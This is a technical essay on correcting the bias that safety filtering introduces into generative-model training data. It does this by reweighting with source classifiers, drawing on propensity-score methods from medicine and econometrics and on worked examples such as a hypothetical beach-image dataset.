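Rosenbaum and Rubin made the general version of this argument in 1983. They called a function of the covariates a balancing score if treated and untreated patients with the same value of it have the same distribution of covariates. The full list of covariates is the finest balancing score, and the propensity score is the coarsest. A developer who gives the classifier only the features f gets the propensity score for f, which balances f and anything that can be computed from f. Any other feature returns to its original distribution only if, among items with the same f, removal by the filter did not depend on that feature.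 Choosing how smooth the classifier should be therefore means choosing which features to balance.

Other researchers who estimate density ratios want features that lose no information. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) and *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) both prove that a ratio computed from transformed data equals the ratio computed from the raw data if the transformation is invertible, meaning that one can recover the raw data from the transformed data. Both groups wanted the full ratio, but after a fixed safety filter the full ratio is the constant r, so the developer needs features that lose information.

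OpenAI's classifier lost information when CLIP turned an image into numbers, and again when the linear probe reduced those numbers to a single sum. Images with the same sum get the same weight, however much they differ otherwise. If the keep probability depends on CLIP's numbers only through this sum, the sum is a balancing score for all of them. Otherwise, some features that CLIP can distinguish will stay skewed after reweighting.

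The origin of the features matters too. Fang and colleagues tried features from a network they had trained on the skewed data without weights. The features reflected the skew, and the resulting weights were only slightly better than those computed without a feature extractor. A developer should therefore be wary of features from a model trained only on filtered data, since it may never have learned to distinguish the kinds of item the filter removed.

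### Four classifiers on one dataset

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, half show women and half show men. Beaches appear in 1,000 of the images of women and 500 of the images of men. A filter for sexual content removes 60% of the beach images of each gender and nothing else. It leaves 4,400 images of women, 400 of them on beaches, and 4,700 of men, 200 of them on beaches. Images of women fall from 50% of the data to 48.4%, beach scenes fall from 20% of the images of women to 9.1%, and the overall keep rate is 0.91.

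The table compares four classifiers, from one that uses no features to one that has learned the filter. Accuracy is the largest share of images that each can assign to the correct dataset, given equal numbers from both.

| What the classifier uses | Weights | Women's share of the data | Beach scenes among images of women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 for every image | 48.4% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
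| Gender | 1.034 for women, 0.968 for men | 50.0% | 9.1% | 50.8% |
| Beach or not | 2.275 for beach, 0.91 for the rest | 50.0% | 20.0% | 54.2% |
| The filter's exact rule | 0.91 for every image | 48.4% | 9.1% | 54.5% |

Weighting by gender restores the share of women, but the model would still train on data in which women appear on beaches less than half as often as they originally did. A developer who checked only the share of women would miss this.

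Weights based on whether an image shows a beach correct both numbers, even though the classifier does not use gender. This works because the filter removed more images of women only because more of them showed beaches. With a weight of 2.275, the 400 remaining beach images of women count as 910. The other 4,000 images of women have a weight of 0.91 and count as 3,640, so images of women make up 4,550 of the weighted total of 9,100.

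For the last row, suppose the filter measures bare skin and removes the beach images that score highest. A classifier that has learned this rule no longer groups the surviving beach images with the removed ones. It gives every surviving image 0.91, so weighting leaves the data as skewed as before.

The beach weights work this well only because the filter removes the same proportion of beach images from both genders. Suppose it removes 70% of the beach images of women and 40% of those of men, still 900 images in total. The beach weights don't change, but they now leave women at 47.5% of the data, hardly better than the 47.3% without weights. To restore the balance, the classifier has to combine both features, giving a weight of 3.03 to women on beaches and 1.52 to men on beaches. A linear model with one coefficient for "woman" and another for "beach" cannot produce these weights, because gender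 affects survival only on beaches. The right degree of smoothness therefore depends on how the filter behaves, so a developer can't always choose the simplest model.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The most accurate classifier in the table is as useless as the one that knows nothing. None of the accuracies looks impressive, because every filtered image also belongs to the unfiltered data. With equal numbers from both datasets, no source classifier can have an accuracy above

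1 – r/2

At best, the classifier correctly labels every draw from the filtered data and every removed image, and gets the remaining unfiltered draws wrong. For DALL·E 2, with r at about 0.95, the maximum accuracy was about 52.5%. A classifier with that accuracy would have learned the filters perfectly, so its weights would have had no effect.

Medical researchers have often chosen propensity models by how well they predict treatment. The 2009 revision of *Do Instrumental Variables Belong in Propensity Scores?* (Bhattacharya and Vogt, 2007) reviewed 20 recent medical articles and 20 from economics. Among the medical articles, 80% mentioned predicting treatment as a reason to include a variable, and 35% mentioned predicting the outcome. In economics the figures were 45% and 55%. A common measure of predictive ability is the c statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient has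 a higher estimated score than a randomly chosen untreated one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

In *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006) tested whether a better predictor of treatment makes a better propensity model. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients each, with a known treatment effect of 0.5 on a log scale. One variable affected both treatment and outcome (a confounder), another affected only the outcome, and a third only the treatment. They fitted a propensity model for every combination of the three. The table gives the most informative results.

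| Variables in the propensity model | c statistic | Bias of the estimated effect | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.594 | 0.039 |
| Treatment-only | 0.76 | 0.734 | 0.046 |
| Confounder | 0.67 | –0.003 | 0.032 |
| Confounder and outcome-only | 0.67 | –0.003 | 0.022 |
| All three | 0.82 | –0.006 | 0.031 |

The best model had a c statistic of only 0.67. Adding the treatment-only variable raised the c statistic to 0.82 and the variance by about 40%, without usefully reducing the bias. That variable alone predicted treatment better than the best model did, but adjusting for it alone gave a worse estimate than not adjusting at all. Brookhart and colleagues got these results by entering the score into a regression. When they instead sorted patients into five groups by score, adding the treatment-only variable to the best model more than quadrupled the variance.

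A good fit doesn't show that a model includes everything it should, either. *Weaknesses of goodness-of-fit tests for evaluating propensity score models* describes simulations that left out an important confounder to see whether the c statistic and a standard test of fit would reveal the omission. The researchers judged such tests weak for this purpose. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide to common pitfalls, advises researchers to use their knowledge of the subject to choose variables that affect the outcome, and to leave out those that affect only the treatment.

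When this advice is applied to a filter, the treatment corresponds to surviving the filter, and the outcome corresponds to what the trained model does. The match is loose because a medical study usually has one main outcome, while a generative model has as many as there are things it can draw or write. Almost any visible feature of an image can affect some output, so the features that predict survival but not any output are mostly by-products of the filter itself.

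### Features that predict only survival

Suppose the developer of the beach dataset gives the source classifier the outputs of an earlier version of the filter. That version flags 95% of the 900 removed images and, through random errors, 1% of the 9,100 survivors. The 91 flagged survivors each get a weight of about 9.5, and the others get about 0.91, so 1% of the images carry more than 9% of the total weight. But these very large weights correct nothing, because the 91 are a random sample of the survivors. Women stay at 48.4% of the data, and beach scenes at 9.1% of the images of women. This classifier's accuracy is 54.2%, the same as that of the beach classifier, which made the full correction.

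A feature like this can also worsen whatever skew remains. Bhattacharya and Vogt worked out what happens when a researcher has failed to measure some confounder and adds a variable that affects only treatment. Under linear adjustment, the added variable multiplies the existing bias by

1 / (1 – R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in treatment that the variable explains. If it explains half, the bias doubles. Some of the variation in who gets treated has nothing to do with the outcome, and this part is what makes a fair comparison possible. Adjusting for the variable discards some of that useful variation and leaves the distorting part in place. The formula fits the simulation by Brookhart and colleagues well. Their settings imply that the treatment-only variable explained about 20% of the variation in treatment, so the bias of 0.594 should have risen to about 0.74. They found 0.734.

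The formula doesn't apply directly to weights on surviving images, but the same thing can happen to them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, half of women and half of men, and half of each group are in a file format that the filter often misreads. The format has no effect on what a model learns from the picture. In the ordinary format, the filter keeps 90% of the images of women and all the images of men. In the misread format, it keeps 20% and 40%. Women make up 44% of the survivors. A source classifier that uses only the format gives the ordinary images a weight of 0.66 and the misread ones 2.08, which lowers women's share to 40%. The share falls because the larger weight goes to the format in which the filter removed the most images, and the surviving images in that format are also the most skewed.

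Developers should treat features that predict only whether an example survives the filter as a possible source of bias as well as noise. Such features would only make the weights noisier if the classifier used every feature that mattered. After a safety filter it never quite does, because the survivors in any group are not a random sample of that group.

Researchers who use very large propensity models have a practical way to find such features. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* describes models with 10,000 to 100,000 covariates, included whether or not they were known confounders. The researchers first computed each covariate's correlation with treatment, then removed highly correlated covariates when existing medical knowledge gave no reason to think they affected the outcome. A developer can likewise rank features by their correlation with surviving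 the filter and inspect the top of the list by hand. The developer should remove the scores of related filters, file formats and other technical traces, but keep features such as bare skin or a beach, however strongly they predict that an image will be filtered out, because they are part of what the model will learn to draw.

### The case for more flexibility

The medical literature gives several reasons not to make the classifier as simple as possible, even though a flexible one may learn the filter. The first is that reweighting won't correct the skew in an important feature if the classifier leaves that feature out. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* argues that a propensity model doesn't need to be small, and that omitting even variables that weakly predict the outcome can do more harm than including them. It also warns against stepwise selection,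 in which software adds or drops variables according to how well they predict treatment, because this can miss a confounder that is weakly related to treatment but strongly related to the outcome. After a safety filter, such a feature might be membership in a small minority group. If the group's images were 0.1% of the data and the filter removed half of them, recognizing the group would hardly improve the source classifier's accuracy, yet the model would have half as many examples of the group to learn from.

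The size of the dataset also favours more features. In a second simulation, Brookhart and colleagues found that in very small studies, omitting a true confounder can improve the estimate if the confounder is strongly related to treatment and only weakly to the outcome, because including it increases variance more than it reduces bias. This held in a much narrower range of cases with 2,500 patients than with 500, since variance falls as a study grows but the bias from an omitted confounder remains. With hundreds of millions of images, bias will usually be the larger problem, although a rare kind of image may still have only a few hundred examples left after filtering.

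A large feature set may capture things that nobody labelled. *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score* makes this case for electronic health records, which typically hold tens of thousands of variables. A record may not include a measure of frailty, but many of its entries are related to frailty, so a model that uses all of them may adjust for it indirectly. CLIP's numbers could do the same for an image category that the developer never thought of. This argument conflicts with the advice to choose features from knowledge of the subject, and relying on it is riskier after a filter than in medicine, because a classifier with enough features can reconstruct the filter's score as easily as an unlabelled category.

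A surprising result in econometrics also supports flexibility. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, showed that weights from a flexible estimate of the propensity score can give more precise results than weights from the true score. Their simplest example is close to the filtering problem. A researcher wants the average of some quantity, but each unit's value has a 50% chance of being missing, regardless of which of two groups the unit belongs to.

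Suppose a random process with a keep probability of 0.5 keeps 55 of 100 images of women and 48 of 100 images of men. The true weight is 2 for every image, which leaves women at 53.4% of the weighted data. Weights based on the estimated keep probabilities, 0.55 and 0.48, bring both groups back to exactly 100. Estimated weights therefore correct accidental imbalance as well as systematic imbalance. This also explains why the outcome-only variable reduced the variance for Brookhart and colleagues, since that variable was also slightly unbalanced by chance in each dataset.

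For a filtered dataset, the gain in precision is small. If a filter kept each of a million images of women with probability 0.5, the number kept would typically differ from the expected number by about 0.1%. The result matters more as a reason to doubt that the classifier should recover the "true" keep probability, since its purpose is to make the weighted data match the target.

### Undersmoothing

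Engineers usually set a classifier's flexibility by cross-validation. They fit the classifier on part of the data, measure its errors on the rest, and choose the setting that predicts best. Ertefaie, Hejazi and van der Laan (2020) found in *Nonparametric inverse probability weighted estimators based on the highly adaptive lasso* that cross-validation makes a propensity model too smooth for weighting. Using a more flexible model than cross-validation would is called undersmoothing.

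Ertefaie and colleagues' method builds on the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets some to exactly zero. Researchers widely use the lasso to fit large propensity models, as *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* notes. The "highly adaptive" version predicts treatment from many step functions, each of which switches from 0 to 1 when one or more variables pass certain values. A single limit on the total size of the coefficients controls how flexible the model is. Ertefaie and colleagues start from the limit that cross-validation chooses, then loosen it.

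They tested the method on simulated datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 people, where every keep probability was above 0.15. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. The intervals did so in only about 50% of repetitions with the cross-validated model, but in about 95% with undersmoothing. With an ordinary logistic regression that had the wrong form, the rate fell towards zero as the datasets grew.

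Cross-validation fails here because it optimizes individual predictions rather than the weighted average. A model that is slightly too smooth has less random error, but it makes small errors in the same direction for many similar people. That tradeoff is good for predicting one person's treatment, but a weighted average over the whole dataset cancels most of the random errors and adds up the systematic ones.

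The rule for when to stop loosening the limit is the most useful part for a developer. In the researchers' main version, they also fit a model that predicts the outcome, then choose the limit at which this quantity is closest to zero:

average of Q(x) · (A – e(x)) / e(x)

Here Q(x) is the predicted outcome for a person with features x who receives the treatment, and A is 1 for treated people and 0 for others. Multiplying out gives the weighted total of Q over treated people minus the unweighted total over everyone, all divided by the number of people. The rule therefore checks balance by selecting the model whose weights make the treated group match the whole population on the predicted outcome. A second version, which needs no outcome model, checks balance on every step function that the propensity model uses. Because e(x) is in the denominator, this version starts to penalise flexibility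 once the weights become large. The researchers measure both quantities on data not used to train the propensity model.

On real data, the difference was modest. In a study of 1,566 smokers, Ertefaie and colleagues estimated how much weight people gained after quitting. Undersmoothing gave almost the same answer as a plain logistic regression, and its confidence intervals were about 12% narrower. The severe failures occurred in simulations, so a developer shouldn't assume that a linear probe is far off just because a richer model exists.

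### Where the two lines of advice conflict

OpenAI advised keeping the classifier simpler than it could be, while the work on undersmoothing recommends making it more complex than prediction requires. Both recommendations can be right because they rest on different assumptions about selection. Hirano and colleagues and Ertefaie and colleagues assume that every kind of person, however finely described, has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. As their models become more flexible, the estimates approach a true probability between 0 and 1. With a fixed filter, the true probability for a fully described image is 0 or 1, so as the classifier becomes more flexible, its weights eventually approach the constant weight.

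Ertefaie and colleagues warn about a mild form of this problem. When some propensity scores are already close to 0, undersmoothing can push the estimates closer still and make the weights unstable. Scores close to 0 are normal near a safety filter's threshold.

Developers can therefore decide separately how much detail the classifier uses about content and how much it uses about the filter's decisions. It can have separate weights for women on beaches, men on beaches and children in swimming pools without having access to the filter's score, or it can use little besides that score, like the classifier that used the earlier filter's verdicts. Developers should want detail in the features they hope to restore, including combinations of them, and little or none in features that reveal the filter's individual decisions. The separation can't be complete, because a filter for sexual content bases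 its score on content. A classifier that describes clothing and pose in enough detail will come close to the filter's rule even without the score. At some point, more detail about content stops helping, and developers can find that point only by measuring.

### Choosing a classifier by balance

The first step, before fitting any classifier, is to list the features that matter for the model's behaviour. For an image generator, these might include gender, age, skin tone, occupation and setting, plus any combinations where the developer expects trouble. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* describes two schools of thought in medicine about which variables to include. One, which it attributes to Rubin, includes only predictors of treatment, so that researchers can fit the propensity model without consulting the outcome. The other includes predictors of the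 outcome, whether or not they predict treatment. The second school is the better guide to what to list. Developers can still keep the main benefit of the first by fixing the weights before they train the generative model, so that nobody can adjust them to make the outputs look right.

Developers should give the classifier some of the listed features and hold others back for checking. OpenAI's count of caption keywords was one such check. Developers will compare several classifiers on the held-out features, so they would be wise to reserve a few of those features for a final check on the classifier they choose.

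Next, the developer fits a series of increasingly flexible classifiers. The first could use a few labels such as gender and setting, the next two could be linear probes on a small embedding and then a larger one, and the last could be a neural network fine-tuned on the images themselves. *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* reports a similar series of eight lasso propensity models for health records. The simplest used only hand-picked variables. Others added codes from insurance claims and health records, and the richest also used features from clinical text, including embeddings.

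Each item's weight should come from a classifier that was not trained on that item. The researchers who fitted the eight models split their data into ten groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other nine. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (Thomas, Denault and colleagues, 2026) does much the same when it uses a classifier's odds to correct a large biased dataset towards a smaller and better one. This precaution matters more as classifiers become more flexible. A large network can memorise which of its training images were labelled "filtered", and it would then give those images weights near zero for reasons unrelated to the filter.

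For every classifier in the series, the developer then computes the balance on the held-out features and the spread of the weights. Balance is how closely the features' weighted frequencies in the filtered data match their frequencies in the target. If the target is the harmless part of the unfiltered data, the developer has to estimate its frequencies from the labelled sample. The spread, measured for example by the standard deviation, matters because a wide spread makes training depend on fewer items.

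The spread of the weights and the balance they achieve have to be read together. In the beach dataset, with the weights scaled to average 1 over the survivors before rounding, the standard deviation is 0.03 for the gender weights, 0.34 for the beach weights and 0.85 for the weights based on the earlier filter. It is zero for the constant weight from the exact rule, so a narrow spread can mean either that the filter changed little or that the classifier has learned the filter. Balance distinguishes the two cases. If the weights are nearly equal and the held-out features still differ from the target, the classifier is either too simple or has learned the filter. An accuracy close to 1 – r/2 indicates the latter. Accuracy has no other use here, and a developer should never choose a classifier because it is more accurate.

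As the classifier becomes more flexible, balance should improve, then level off, and eventually get worse as the classifier approaches the filter's rule. A sensible choice is the simplest classifier beyond which balance improves by no more than sampling error. If two classifiers balance the held-out features equally well, the one with the narrower spread of weights is better. If one important feature stays unbalanced at every level of flexibility, adding it to the classifier is likely to help more than using a larger network.

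For DALL·E 2, OpenAI published results only for the linear probe. The probe's weights helped with most of the keywords, but without results from other classifiers, we can't tell whether the rest needed a more flexible classifier or a simpler one.

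## When the classifier's probabilities are wrong

The balance check on held-out features averages over many items, so a classifier can pass it and still give some items badly wrong weights. The errors are usually worst for the items with the largest weights.

### Why small errors become large

If a filter keeps 2% of a certain kind of photo, the keep probability e is 0.02 and the weight, 1/e, is 50. If the developer estimates e as 0.01 instead, the weight doubles to 100. The same error of 0.01 at e = 0.5 changes the weight only from 2 to 2.04. For small errors, the change in the weight is roughly the error divided by e².

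Overestimates and underestimates of e don't cancel out in the weights. If half of these photos get an estimate of 0.01 (a weight of 100) and half get 0.03 (a weight of 33), the average estimate is correct at 0.02, but the average weight is 67 instead of 50.

The weights are most sensitive to the source classifier's probabilities when those probabilities are near 1. Raising a probability from 0.8 to 0.81 increases the weight from 4 to 4.3, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the weight from 49 to 99.

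A classifier can also rank every item correctly and produce useless weights. In the cats and dogs example, the right probabilities were 0.6 for a dog and 0.43 for a cat. An overconfident classifier might give 0.69 and 0.36. It still ranks every dog above every cat, so its accuracy and c statistic don't change. But its odds are the squares of the right ones, 2.25 and 0.56 instead of 1.5 and 0.75. The 125 dogs then count as 281 and the 250 cats as 141, so weighting changes the data from two-thirds cats to two-thirds dogs.

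### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Statisticians call a model misspecified when its form can't represent the true probabilities. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested what happens when the misspecification is mild. They simulated a survey in which half the people didn't answer, and tried to estimate the average answer for everyone. The true average was 210 overall, 200 among people who answered and 220 among those who didn't.

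In Kang and Schafer's simulation, four normally distributed variables determined both a person's answer and the probability that the person responded. The analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables, such as exp(z/2) in place of z, and fitted ordinary regression models to them. In one sample of 200 that Kang and Schafer examined closely, the propensity model looked sound. Its predicted log-odds had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct model, and a standard test gave no reason to change its form.

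The table shows the errors over 1,000 simulated samples of each size. Root mean squared error weights large errors more heavily, while the median error is unaffected by how large the errors were in the worst half of the samples.

| Method | Models | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Correct | 3.86 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
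| Inverse probability weighting | Wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Five groups by propensity score | Wrong | 4.28 | 3.19 | 2.83 |
| Regression predictions, no weights | Wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Doubly robust, combining weights and regression | Both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

A plain average of the people who answered would miss by about 10. With 1,000 people, the wrong weights had a larger root mean squared error than no weights. The median error was only 2.80, so weighting usually helped, but it produced very large errors in a few samples.

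In a published reply, *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation and traced the worst failures to single respondents. In one sample, a respondent whose true inverse probability was 38.7 got an estimate of 17,068. The weights of the roughly 500 respondents should add up to about 1,000, so this one would have about 94% of the total. Robins and colleagues also warned that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure such lopsided errors reliably. The apparent worsening with sample size may therefore be partly chance, but there was no sign that more data would fix the problem.

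Regression predictions beat every doubly robust method in Kang and Schafer's study when both models were wrong, and this result became the main point of dispute. Robins and colleagues argued that the example happened to favour regression, because the original four variables predicted the answers almost perfectly and the wrong regression extrapolated well to the people who didn't answer. They then swapped the missing and observed answers. With 1,000 people and both models wrong, regression had a root mean squared error of 5.2, compared with 4.0 for inverse weighting and 3.0 to 3.4 for the doubly robust methods.

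Neither side defended inverse weighting when the weights vary this much. Robins and colleagues advised analysts in that position either not to estimate the average or to show how the answer changes across many models. A developer can similarly compute weights from several plausible classifiers and compare the weighted frequencies of important features.

More data reduces random error, but not the error from a model of the wrong form. That error can therefore persist in a training set, even though training sets are far larger than these simulated surveys and a safety filter usually removes far less than half the data. OpenAI's linear probe has the same form as Kang and Schafer's propensity model, with log-odds that change at a constant rate as each feature increases. If the true relationship is curved, the probe will probably be least accurate at the extremes, where the weights are largest.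 Kang and Schafer found a simple partial remedy in replacing the logistic curve with one that approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, which cut the bias and root mean squared error of the wrong model by nearly half in samples of 1,000.

### Trees and forests

Another response is to use a classifier that automatically finds nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables. Lee, Lessler and Stuart compared several in 2010 and found that boosted trees and random forests, which combine many small decision trees, gave much less bias than logistic regression. Their follow-up, *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011), gives detailed results for simulated studies of 500 people with ten covariates. They weighted untreated people by the odds of treatment, the same form of weight OpenAI used.

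Logistic regression did well when the true propensity model was a plain logistic regression. In the hardest scenario, the true model also included ten interactions between covariates and three squared terms, which the fitted model omitted. Logistic regression's estimates of the treatment effect were then off by 30.3%, compared with 11.6% for random forests, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 64.3% of the time.

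Random forests had this advantage even though their weights were just as extreme. In the hardest scenario, the largest weight was 177 for random forests and 98 for logistic regression. Lee and colleagues attributed the logistic model's worse results to its systematic errors rather than to large weights as such. A large weight on an example may be correct if the filter removed nearly everything like it.

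Boosted trees had few extreme weights, with a maximum of about 20, and their estimates were about as good as those of random forests. Lee and colleagues stopped adding trees when the covariates were best balanced, rather than when the model best predicted treatment. *Evaluating treatment effectiveness under model misspecification* also describes selecting boosted trees for balance. Developers who use trees should do the same, because trees split the data at thresholds and a safety filter is a threshold. In these simulations, treatment was partly random, so the trees had no exact rule to learn.

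### Calibration on held-out data

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each image in a group a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, 80% of the group should come from that data. Choi and colleagues, whose method OpenAI adopted, recommend checking this on held-out images before computing weights, and recalibrating the classifier if necessary.

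They suggest Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to held-out data with one input, the classifier's log-odds. The overconfident cats and dogs classifier had log-odds twice as large as they should have been. Platt scaling would halve them, which would bring the weights back to 1.5 and 0.75.

Platt scaling can only shift the log-odds and multiply them by a constant. Thomas and colleagues also mention isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. It can therefore correct errors that occur only at the top of the range, but doing so takes a lot of held-out data. Among 1,000 held-out images with scores near the top, about 20 will come from the filtered data if the right probability is 0.98, and about 10 if it is 0.99. This difference doubles the weight but would barely change the average calibration error over all images, so developers should check the highest scores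 separately.

Another check needs no held-out data. Apart from sampling noise, correct weights of r/e average 1 over the filtered data. The overconfident weights for cats and dogs average 1.125, so something is wrong. Developers should check this average before rescaling the weights, because rescaling them to average 1 hides the error.

Choi and colleagues call calibration necessary but insufficient. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when half the images come from each dataset, but all its weights are 1, so reweighting changes nothing. Calibration guarantees only that the weights restore the original distribution of the classifier's scores, not of features that vary among images with the same score. Within that limit, calibration helps as much in training a generative model as in estimating an average, because it improves the weights.

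### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting means dividing the data into parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other parts. It applies directly to generative models.

Dividing the data needs extra care after safety filtering because every image in the filtered data is also in the unfiltered data. Suppose an image's unfiltered copy is in the training parts and its filtered copy is in the part being scored. A powerful classifier can have memorised the image with the label "unfiltered" and give the filtered copy too large a weight. Both copies, and any near-duplicates, should therefore go in the same part.

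Cross-fitting prevents errors due to memorisation but does not correct a misspecified model. The results also depend on how the data are divided. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, applied six doubly robust methods to the study of 1,566 smokers that Ertefaie and colleagues had used. The six estimates of weight gain typically differed by up to 0.15 kg when Karim divided the data once, and by 0.07 kg after many repeated divisions. A developer could likewise average each item's weight over several divisions.

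### Solving for balance directly

The methods so far estimate probabilities first and check balance afterwards. Imai and Ratkovic's covariate balancing propensity score, from 2014, makes balance part of the fitting. To see the difference, let A be 1 for an item that survives the filter and 0 for one that doesn't. Ordinary logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that, for every feature x,

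average of (A – e(x)) · x = 0

over the unfiltered data. An error at e = 0.02 counts no more here than the same error at e = 0.5. In its simplest form, Imai and Ratkovic's method instead solves

average of (A – e(x)) / e(x) · x = 0

Dividing by e makes an error at e = 0.02 count 25 times as much as one at e = 0.5, which reflects its larger effect on the weights. The equation also holds exactly when the weighted survivors have the same average x as the unfiltered data.

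Hainmueller's entropy balancing (2012) computes weights without modeling the keep probability. The developer lists the averages that must match, and the method finds the weights that make them match exactly while staying as close to equal as possible.

Balancing is closely related to regression. Robins and colleagues show that if 1/e is a linear function of the features, with coefficients determined by equations like the second one above, the weighted average equals the ordinary regression estimate. Balancing can therefore avoid the disastrous weights in Kang and Schafer's example, but it can also fail where regression fails.

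A medical study usually needs the average of one outcome. Matching the averages of the balanced features is enough if that outcome is a linear function of them. But a generative model learns a whole distribution, including how features combine. In the version of the beach dataset where the filter removed 70% of the beach images of women and 40% of those of men, entropy balancing can restore the exact overall shares of women (50%) and beaches (15%). Beach scenes then make up about 16% of the images of women, down from 20% before filtering, and about 14% of the images of men, up from 10%. Adding "women on beaches" to the list of balanced features fixes this, but the developer has to think of that combination first.

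Kernel mean matching, which Choi, Liao and Ermon describe, uses a measure of similarity between pairs of items to match averages over an effectively unlimited set of features, so nobody has to list the features. With a suitable measure, matching all these averages would match the whole distribution. No weights can do that after a fixed safety filter, because the removed images are missing. Comparing pairs also takes a great deal of computation when there are hundreds of millions of images.

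Balancing therefore seems most useful as a final correction. The developer can start with the classifier's weights and change them as little as possible until the averages of the most important features match the target's. Since the method needs only the target's averages, it also works when the target is the harmless part of the data and those averages come from a labelled sample. The balanced features can no longer serve as an independent check, so the developer still has to leave other features out of the balancing for that purpose.

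### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust methods combine weights with a model that predicts the outcome. In Kang and Schafer's survey, the outcome model m(x) predicts an answer for everyone, including the people who didn't respond. The weights then correct for the model's errors among those who did:

estimate = average of m(x) + average of A · (y – m(x)) / e(x)

Both averages are over the whole sample, and y is a person's actual answer. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero, so the second term adds no bias even with the wrong weights. If the keep probabilities are right, the second term removes any bias in the outcome model. The estimate is therefore right in large samples if either model is right. As Karim explains, when both are somewhat wrong, the product of their errors limits the remaining bias. Halving both errors therefore cuts that limit to a quarter.

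Doubly robust estimation gives little protection when e is close to zero, because the formula still divides by e. In the sample where Robins and colleagues found an inverse probability of 17,068, the standard doubly robust estimate was –2,213, while the true average was 210. Karim advises researchers to check overlap before choosing between doubly robust methods.

This remedy transfers to training less well than the others. The outcome model would have to predict how each removed image would have changed the generative model, and that effect changes with every update. The developer could compute the effect exactly from the removed images, but that would mean training on them.

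Doubly robust estimation is more useful for measurement. Suppose a developer wants to know how common some feature was in the unfiltered data, but doesn't want people to look at the removed images. An automatic tagger could label every image, and people could label a sample of the images that the filter kept. The weighted differences between the human labels and the tagger's would then correct the tagger's estimate.

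### How well estimated weights have worked

Choi and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions. They divided the CelebA photos into biased sets, in which 90% or 80% of the faces were women, and reference sets with equal numbers of women and men. The reference sets were 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the biased ones. They used BigGAN as the image generator.

With weights, a sample of 100 images from the 90% setting contained 52 women and 48 men. Without them, 67% of the faces in a sample were women. Averaged over the four reference sizes, the weights also reduced bias by 25.0% compared with a generator that was told which set each photo came from. Image quality was slightly lower. Generators trained only on the reference set produced no recognisable faces. In a harder test, where the sets differed in both gender and hair colour, the weights reduced bias by 32.5% compared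 with no weights, but by only 4.4% compared with the labelled generator.

The classifier's probabilities were good in these tests. In the 90% setting, its cross-entropy, a measure of error in its probabilities, was 0.605, close to the lowest possible value of 0.591. But the correct weights were only 0.56 for women and 5 for men, so no photo needed a weight so large that a small error in probability could double it. Choi and colleagues had also divided the photos by known attributes, not with a filter applied to each photo. The classifier therefore had no filter rule to learn, and greater accuracy could only bring its weights closer to the correct ones.

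Classifiers do much worse when the two datasets lie far apart, a problem that Rhodes and colleagues studied in 2020. Choi, Liao and Ermon illustrate it with two bell curves of width 1, centred at m and –m. The true density ratio is exp(2mx), so a logistic regression should learn a coefficient of 2m. But if m is large, nearly all points from one curve are positive and nearly all from the other are negative. With m = 3 and 100 points from each, zero separates the two samples perfectly about three times in four. A larger coefficient then always fits better, so the coefficient can grow without limit and the estimated ratios become meaningless. The number of points needed to avoid this grows exponentially with m².

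Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a series of intermediate datasets between the two, estimating the ratio at each step, and multiplying the results. A developer who filters lightly shouldn't need this for the dataset as a whole. If the filter removes 5% of the items, the other 95% are in both the filtered and unfiltered data, so a classifier can't completely separate the two. The problem can still arise within a kind of item that the filter almost eliminated, or when the developer uses a separate, carefully chosen collection as the reference.

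Thomas and colleagues measured how much worse results get when weights are estimated rather than known. For Bayesian inference, they multiplied each data point's log-likelihood by its weight, much as a developer multiplies each item's loss. In one simulation, they drew 200 points from a bell curve centred at 0 with a width of 2, and 50 from the target, a bell curve centred at 1 with a width of 1. They used weights to estimate the target's mean from the 200 points, and repeated this 100 times. The table includes the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give about the same precision.

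| Weights | Average error | Root mean squared error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –1.005 | 1.016 | 200 |
| True density ratio | –0.001 | 0.072 | 115 |
| Estimated by the classifier | –0.100 | 1.107 | 103 |
| Estimated, then raised to the power 0.75 | –0.162 | 0.953 | 116 |

The estimated weights removed 90% of the bias on average, but they varied so much between repetitions that the root mean squared error was slightly higher than without weights. This happened even though the problem looked easy, with no correct weight above 2.4. The cause is probably the classifier, a logistic regression on powers of x up to the fourth, which can be badly wrong in the tails when fitted to only 250 points. The average effective sample size was close to its value for the true weights, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

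Raising the weights to the power 0.75 made them slightly more stable but removed less of the bias. The same change would turn the cat and dog weights into 0.81 and 1.36, so dogs would make up 46% of the data instead of 50%.

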